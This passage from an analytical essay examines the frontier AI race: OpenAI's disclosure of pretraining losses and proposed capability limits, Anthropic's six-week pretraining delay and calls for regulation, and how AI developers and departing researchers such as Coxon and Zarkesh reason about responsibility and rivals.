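In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text, or token, in a huge body of data. Developers measure progress by the loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that come next. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki reported losses on the company's own computer code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A recent model with a loss of about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as developers usually do, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, and 0.76 means 47%.

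Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on a limit and promise not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. He admits that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

Sharing the data looks like a real sacrifice by OpenAI. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, collects reactions to it. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, called the data amazingly valuable to the public. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and frequent critic of the company, thanked it for sharing and added, "More than Anthropic did!"

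In the race model, a leader that reveals its position can make everyone less careful. But teams in the model can use information only to race. Companies that want a common limit need to know each other's positions, so the disclosure makes more sense as a first step towards an agreement than as a move in a race.

The measure ignores everything a model learns after pretraining. Thezvi reads the graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was released almost three years later and was far more capable. A 2023 agreement not to go below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of the progress up to late 2025. Companies also train and test on different data, and Microsoft's head of AI says their scores aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki acknowledges both weaknesses.

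He did not name a first limit or a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the proposal also leaves open what the milestone is and who would verify it. OpenAI had already raised the general idea in May 2023, when it suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast capability grows each year. It then kept racing for three and a half years before adding the data in 2026.

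### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model from November until January at the earliest. The company wanted the extra six weeks or more to improve security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to work on its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up nearly half of its lead.

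Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to make later ones more capable. It is also delaying the general release of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

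Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. The announcement came eleven days after the company's stock-market listing. Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it was delaying a new model by more than a month. *Same Song, New Ticker*, though firmly sceptical, takes this as evidence that the schedule really changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But a reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

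Anthropic continued its sales and smaller internal research during the six-week delay, and released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. By Amodei's account, it had given up more earlier in the year, when it held Mythos back from February to June and probably lost a good part of a lead of several months. It had also accepted the consequences of its dispute with the Pentagon. Of these sacrifices, the six-week delay is still the best evidence against the charge that developers who fear a worse rival never slow down.

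In another comment on the post, Roger Dearnaley defended Anthropic for not stopping altogether. If AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic builds it quickly, and a 60% chance when someone else does, it is a bad bet for Anthropic to stop while others continue. In the inequality used for George, Anthropic's risk is 20%, the rival's is 40% and the replacement probability is 1, so the argument passes unless Anthropic's presence adds 20 percentage points or more to the risk.

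The figures are illustrative, but the defence assumes that the rival's risk would stay at 40% if Anthropic stopped. Part of that risk may come from the rival racing because Anthropic is close behind. If the other companies slowed down enough without Anthropic to bring their risk below 20%, stopping would be the safer choice. Dearnaley also compares only two options, and Amodei's essay is mostly about a third.

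### Asking for a rule that binds everyone

Amodei wants Congress to regulate frontier AI. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists his five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and deliberate pacing of the most powerful models. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to improve the next one.

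Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. Amodei calls it an experiment and may lengthen it, but for now it is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the wait the company would accept if its rivals had to do the same. The gap is a rough measure of how much competition limits what Anthropic is willing to do alone.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their response a few hours after Amodei's essay. They proposed limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, which would rise as safety methods improve. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They wanted common standards to avoid putting "those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage", as quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*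 (2026), they complained that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and said that it had paused training and evaluating its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost". They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

In a 2015 email, Altman assumed that powerful AI would arrive and asked only who should build it first. Eleven years later he said that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness. Anyone who holds that view has to accept that, beyond some level of risk, the prospect of a worse rival no longer justifies going ahead.

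The two companies differ on enforcement. Amodei wants government agencies and licensed auditors with the power to block dangerous models. UA.News points out that OpenAI's leaders did not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Some critics see Amodei's plan as a leading company's attempt to write rules that keep others out. They gained an argument in October, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting leaked and an Anthropic lobbyist promised to revise how the bill dealt with state laws. Amodei now says federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed.

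Neither company controls whether such a rule comes about. Amodei writes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support, but that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" in the meantime (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). In September President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the idea an attempt to hold China back. Each government was in effect treating the other as the worse rival.

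Amodei still calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable. He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. thezvi asks whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined, a good question because it separates the argument about rivals from the other two reasons. If Amodei said yes, rivals would be his main reason for opposing a pause. A no would mean that Anthropic is building powerful AI mainly because it thinks the result will be good, with rivals as a supporting reason. Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely, but he doesn't explain what evidence would convince him.

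### Google's four models

While its two main rivals were talking about restraint, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, reports that Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. In September, a Google manager had said the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself.

This is weak evidence that unilateral restraint is futile, because Google must have trained those models well before Anthropic's delay, and it released all four before Amodei announced the delay on 30 November. OpenAI and Anthropic also kept releasing models. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* relays a Washington Post report that the leading companies had done so despite their own calls to slow down. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had expressed support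 for Amodei's September proposal, so Google's leaders can't claim the idea was new to them.

The events do count against one version of the worse-rival argument, that a company in a close race can't slow down at all without dropping out. OpenAI paused in September and Anthropic delayed in November, and both stayed in the race. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay. Both companies chose to slow down for a matter of weeks and could speed up again when they liked, so their conduct doesn't show whether either would give up the lead for a year.

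Anthropic won't see the disadvantage of postponing a training run in November until the resulting model comes out late, some time in 2027. By then a competitor may have passed it, or may have used the same weeks for its own safety work. In January Anthropic will either begin pretraining or extend the delay, which Amodei says it will do if the security and alignment work isn't good enough. OpenAI will reach a comparable point when its next models approach a loss of 0.70. By then it will either have agreed on a limit with at least one competitor or have to decide alone whether to go past that point.

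## What AI developers say about their own responsibility

Unlike Amodei and Altman, most people who build AI can't delay a training run. They work on one part of a large system, and someone else decides when to train it. Researchers have interviewed some of these developers about what they feel responsible for. In September 2026, staff at the leading companies also discussed the question publicly after a colleague resigned.

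### What developers tell interviewers

Tricia Griffin, an ethicist at Maastricht University, interviewed more than 40 senior AI developers for her doctorate. In the university's *AI's moral architects*, she says that developers compartmentalise but know they face ethical choices. Many recognised the ethical side of a task but felt they lacked the tools, or a community of colleagues, to choose well. One had to balance fairness against safety and aimed for a compromise without understanding what the trade-off would involve.

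Griffin thinks developers who object to a request have few options. They can quit, or they can blow the whistle, which often ends a career. They can also do the job badly on purpose or claim that it isn't technically feasible, which she calls "malicious compliance". George could hold back the weapons laboratory in the same way.

In *Excuses, excuses*, Griffin, Green and Welie (2025) drew on existing studies in which researchers asked developers about their moral agency. They considered the answers alongside the excuses associated with the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of blaming anyone for a result that many people helped produce. They concluded that developers feel responsible for more than their role, but have no strong community that examines their ethical choices. Griffin says when developers present their models at conferences, the scrutiny is all technical.

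Her interviewees had agreed to discuss ethics with an ethicist, so they may have thought about ethics more than developers who would have declined. Interviews also can't show what these developers did when a manager was pressing them to deliver code.

### A small share and a race

Griffin describes a form of diffusion of responsibility in which contributing only a small piece of a system gives developers "plausible deniability", which makes it easier to go along. Her example of the harm is the Dutch child benefit scandal, in which an algorithm rated single mothers and people with foreign-sounding names as more likely to commit fraud. Someone had programmed it to do so, but Griffin says nobody considered including the developers in the public discussion that followed.

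Developers who displace responsibility, by contrast, place it on their employer or on the direction of technology itself. Griffin says it suits companies to treat developers as "code monkeys", replaceable cogs who don't ask ethical questions. A developer who accepts that description leaves the ethics to her employer. In a 2022 study by David Gray Widder and colleagues, developers of open-source software for deepfakes (realistic fake videos of real people) appealed to technological inevitability. Companies similarly blame the AI race.

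An engineer who wrote one module can say she played only a small part, whether or not her company has rivals. A chief executive can't say that, but he can cite the race with competitors. When both excuses are used in one company, the engineer leaves the decision to the executive, who says that competitors have already made it for him. The two excuses also need different remedies. A company could reduce the diffusion of responsibility by recording who approved each step, but that wouldn't slow its competitors. An agreement among competitors could end the race without making any engineer's part larger.

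Blaming the race also differs from blaming an authority. The experimenter whom Milgram's volunteers obeyed would have been there without them, but an AI company that blames the race is part of the race its competitors blame.

### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself, and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

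Coxon gave a different explanation for each company. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply taken in what was at stake. People at Anthropic, he wrote, understood the danger, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves" (quoted in TheWrap, *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, 2026). In Bandura's terms, he was accusing OpenAI's staff of disregarding the consequences and Anthropic's of advantageous comparison.

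The belief he attributes to Anthropic is a very broad version of the worse-rival argument. The engineer with the police contract compared herself with one competitor, whose earlier contracts she could read. "No one else" includes OpenAI, Google and every Chinese developer, and evidence against one of them is only weak evidence against the rest.

Coxon then asked researchers at the AI companies whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. That excuse is the no-difference argument, which an employee can easily hold alongside the worse-rival argument. She can use the worse-rival argument to explain why Anthropic should exist and the no-difference argument to explain why her own part in it doesn't matter. But if Anthropic is safer because of the people who work there, what those people insist on matters.

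He also made two points that don't depend on how bad the rivals are. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes him as writing that rushing to make AI safe during a race should "require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to race. He added that nobody should launch such a gamble "from a private company's Slack", meaning its internal chat. A company could be right that it is the safest builder and still have no authority to accept a risk on everyone else's behalf. The seven conditions drawn from George's case leave this objection out, because they cover only whether taking part lowers the risk.

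Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. He said he therefore had nothing to gain by raising Anthropic's value. He still owns shares in OpenAI, though he criticised both companies. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but that he worried about what racing would make it do later. That makes him a useful witness to how his colleagues justified their work, but he didn't claim to have seen any misconduct.

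Sceptics pointed out that The Wall Street Journal had quoted Coxon 18 minutes before his first post appeared. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) answers that people who leave with a message normally brief a newspaper beforehand, and that this has no bearing on whether the message is true.

Anthropic can presumably find another pretraining researcher, so Coxon's absence alone will change little. His public explanation may matter more. Rotblat had to keep his reasons secret, whereas Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days. A similar announcement in 2024 by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI, had about 6 million, according to paddo, who attributes the difference to replies from people who still worked at the companies Coxon criticised.

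### What current staff replied

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He thought the risk from present models was low, but worried about AI that builds its own successors.

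Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising very capable AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers continue their work because of "a mixture of commercial incentives" and a belief that they are racing against less responsible companies. He added that senior employees are generally more concerned than junior ones, and that many staff desperately want to slow down.

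Others went further. Anna Wang of Anthropic, who previously worked at Google DeepMind, wrote that her peers commonly share Coxon's view and that there is no viable scientific plan for the risks of self-improving AI. Her colleague Drake Thomas wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival, an offer that is hard to test because no such trade is available. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), which collected the replies, asked why they had waited so long, and whether Thomas and his colleagues would really give up their shares when Anthropic went public.

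These replies fit Bandura's theory only in part. The companies that White, Bandura and Bero studied disputed the evidence that their products caused harm, but Hubinger and Wang described the possible harm without euphemism or distortion. Anthropic's official statement to CBS was more cautious. As paddo quotes it, the statement referred to "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", which compares the safeguards with those of competitors without indicating whether they are adequate.

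Someone can admit the danger and still disown responsibility, and warning the public might ease their conscience. But Marks gives a reason for staying that has little to do with rivals. He does safety research, which he hopes will make a catastrophe less likely. For him, the question about being replaced is whether another researcher would do that work equally well, whereas Coxon's job had been to make models more capable.

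Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, concludes that the exchange exposed a trap rather than hypocrisy. Everyone involved seems to believe the risk is real, but nobody believes they can stop alone, because that would give the lead to whoever worries least. This fairly describes what the staff say. Whether they are in such a trap depends on how the other companies would respond if one of them slowed down, which the staff could sincerely misjudge.

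According to paddo, Amodei told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." paddo complains that Amodei gave up nothing by saying this, since Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving models and Amodei had just ruled out halting progress. Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run less than three months later, though nobody has shown that Coxon's posts influenced the decision.

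### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh worked at Anthropic for nearly two years, first training models to use computers and then leading a team that ran internal research infrastructure. He quit around the end of August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, published on 26 November and updated on 1 December, Zarkesh (2026) says he left partly because he no longer felt confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better.

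He believes that the founders of Anthropic, his former employer, sincerely wanted AI developers to understand the risks and make sacrifices to avoid them, and that the company hires altruistic people. But he worries that such people can come to accept compromises on safety, because anyone who thinks Anthropic will do more good than its competitors has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. He was disturbed by how much it took for the company to risk falling behind.

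Zarkesh describes a gradual change in Anthropic's strategy. The company was at first unsure whether it should work on making models more capable at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. He also cites the dropped commitment to pause as a concession to competition. Each step can look reasonable to someone who accepted the one before, which may be why he noticed how much had changed only when he looked back.

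Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it doesn't trust others to lead. Zarkesh's central claim in the letter is that this gives the company an incentive to keep a pessimistic view of its competitors' intentions, especially those of Altman and OpenAI, because a kinder view would make its own acceleration harder to justify. He felt the same pressure, writing that "becoming less cynical about other people means becoming less comfortable with your own actions".

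Coxon had similarly told Mills in an interview that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pressing ahead. Zarkesh may have read that interview before he wrote, so the two accounts may not be independent.

### How the comparison comes to resist evidence

Frank Terpil could keep comparing himself with the makers of napalm whatever they did next, but a company that justifies itself by its competitors' carelessness could lose that justification if they become more careful.

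Suppose a researcher joins Anthropic because she believes, on good evidence, that OpenAI is more reckless. Because of her low opinion of OpenAI, she then agrees to do work she would otherwise have refused, such as making models more capable. If she later learns that OpenAI is more careful than she thought, she has less justification for several years of her own work.

The pressure is greatest when a small change in the researcher's estimate would change her decision. In Dearnaley's figures, the risk is 20% with Anthropic and 40% with a rival that is certain to replace it. If we assume that Anthropic's presence adds 5 percentage points, the argument holds as long as the rival's risk is above 25%. The researcher can lower her estimate of that risk from 40% to 30% without much discomfort, because her work still appears to do good. Lowering it from 30% to 24% would mean that her work does harm.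 So she may accept a lot of favourable news about OpenAI and feel open-minded, but start demanding much better evidence just before it would change her decision.

Someone who already distrusts a competitor will usually find a reason to discount evidence of its good intentions, because most evidence about a competitor's intentions is ambiguous. Zarkesh calls OpenAI's publication of its pretraining losses "a true olive branch", but he also admits that OpenAI may expect a limit based on those losses to favour it. A colleague who distrusts OpenAI can adopt the second interpretation and keep her opinion. If OpenAI had kept the figures secret, she could have held that against it too.

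Colleagues would normally correct such a mistake, but hers probably joined for the same reason. Zarkesh writes that biases are hard to recognise among intelligent, well-meaning people who share them. He was already questioning Anthropic's effect on the world, but he didn't see the full extent of his motivated reasoning until he had left and spoken to people elsewhere.

Distrust can also make competitors behave worse. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, raising the enmity between three teams from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 33% to 67%. This assumes that capability ranges from 0 to 1 (μ = 1) and that the teams know nothing about capabilities. Each team can then point to the others' conduct as proof that it was right to distrust them.

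Zarkesh fears this will obstruct an agreement to slow down. Even with outside evaluators, any agreement will involve judgement calls, and each company will have to trust the others to follow its spirit. Every proposal will face reasonable objections, and Anthropic may find it hard to tell which of its own come from a wish to stay ahead.

Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, makes a harsher charge in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, calling Anthropic's reasoning "unfalsifiable circular logic". That goes too far, because evidence about competitors did change Zarkesh's mind. But she quotes a revealing warning from a post Anthropic published in June that slowing down could help "the least cautious actors" catch up. If Anthropic slowed down, though, OpenAI or Google would probably take the lead first, so Anthropic should compare itself with them unless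 it can explain how a more reckless developer would overtake them too.

An incentive to believe something doesn't make it false. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and may have had good reasons to distrust it. OpenAI's managers also have reasons to think badly of a competitor that presents itself as more responsible. The incentive only means that Anthropic's staff should not be the sole judges of how dangerous their competitors are.

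### Evidence that staff want a way out

Zarkesh gives Anthropic "a great deal of credit" for embedding outside evaluators, delaying its next pretraining run and moving many researchers to safety work. He also praises its published alignment research and its work with politicians on regulation. A company whose staff could not learn anything good about their competitors would be unlikely to take such risks, since every week of delay helps those competitors. He no longer thinks the case for Anthropic has to rest on a low opinion of its competitors.

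More than a month before Coxon resigned, employees of several competing companies signed a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It appeared in late July 2026 and had 1,224 signatures when thezvi wrote about it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter says that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, that each is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow down together. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

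An early count compared signatures with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Amodei and Pachocki signed the letter, and their companies endorsed it. The percentages are low partly because these companies also employ salespeople, lawyers and others whom the organisers may not have approached. thezvi notes that far more than 4% of the best-known researchers signed, but that xAI's staff were conspicuously absent.

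The letter matters because someone who uses the race only as an excuse has no reason to want it to end. Sharing a market made participants in Holzmann's study slightly less willing to support a carbon price, but the letter's signatories asked for a way to restrain every company, including their own. They had also looked for an alternative to racing or dropping out.

However, most of them risked little by signing, since their employers agreed, and Anthropic's chief executive had signed too. The letter calls for preparation rather than a slowdown now, so nobody had to change what they were working on. Szilard's 1945 petition called for a more specific decision, and its signatories had to oppose General Groves. Still, both groups tried to change the conditions of their work without leaving it.

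### What people can report about their own motives

Staff replies are good evidence of what people at these companies believe, especially when the admission embarrasses their employer. Hubinger's figure shows that a senior safety researcher considers extinction a serious possibility, but it is a personal estimate, not a measurement of the risk. The replies confirm that the worse-rival argument is one of the reasons developers give themselves for continuing.

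What developers say about their own responsibility can't show how much the appeal to worse rivals influences their decisions. Marks names both commercial incentives and the race, but he can't measure how much each contributes to a colleague's decision, or perhaps to his own. That would require seeing what developers did if the pay disappeared and the rivals remained, or the reverse.

People who resign are not neutral either. In *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, Landymore warns that resignation announcements are often "self-exonerating advertisements" for the person leaving or for a new company. He was writing about Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic until he resigned in February 2026. Sharma wrote that he had seen how hard it is to "let our values govern our actions", but gave almost no details. Landymore could find no obvious commercial motive, since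 Sharma said he hoped to study poetry. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, which is better evidence of his sincerity than anything he wrote, but it doesn't show that he was right about his colleagues or about how OpenAI would behave if Anthropic stopped.

If Zarkesh couldn't recognise his motivated reasoning while he was at Anthropic, as he admits, he can't be certain that he is free of it now. He says he became much more convinced of his reservations in the three months after he quit, which he spent talking to journalists, people in AI safety and employees of other companies. But someone who has given up a good job has a motive to believe that leaving was right, and new acquaintances can share biases too. His explanation of how distrust sustains itself may be correct, but his change of mind doesn't prove it.

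Anthropic could test whether its staff are biased against competitors without relying on anyone's memory. One group of staff could rate descriptions of several companies' safety practices with the company names removed, while a second group rated the same descriptions with the names included. If the second group rated OpenAI's practices lower, either bias or real knowledge of OpenAI's record could explain the difference. To separate the two, the researchers could switch some of the names, so that an Anthropic practice appeared under OpenAI's name. Staff could also write down what they would count as a reason to trust a competitor more, before its next disclosure or broken promise.
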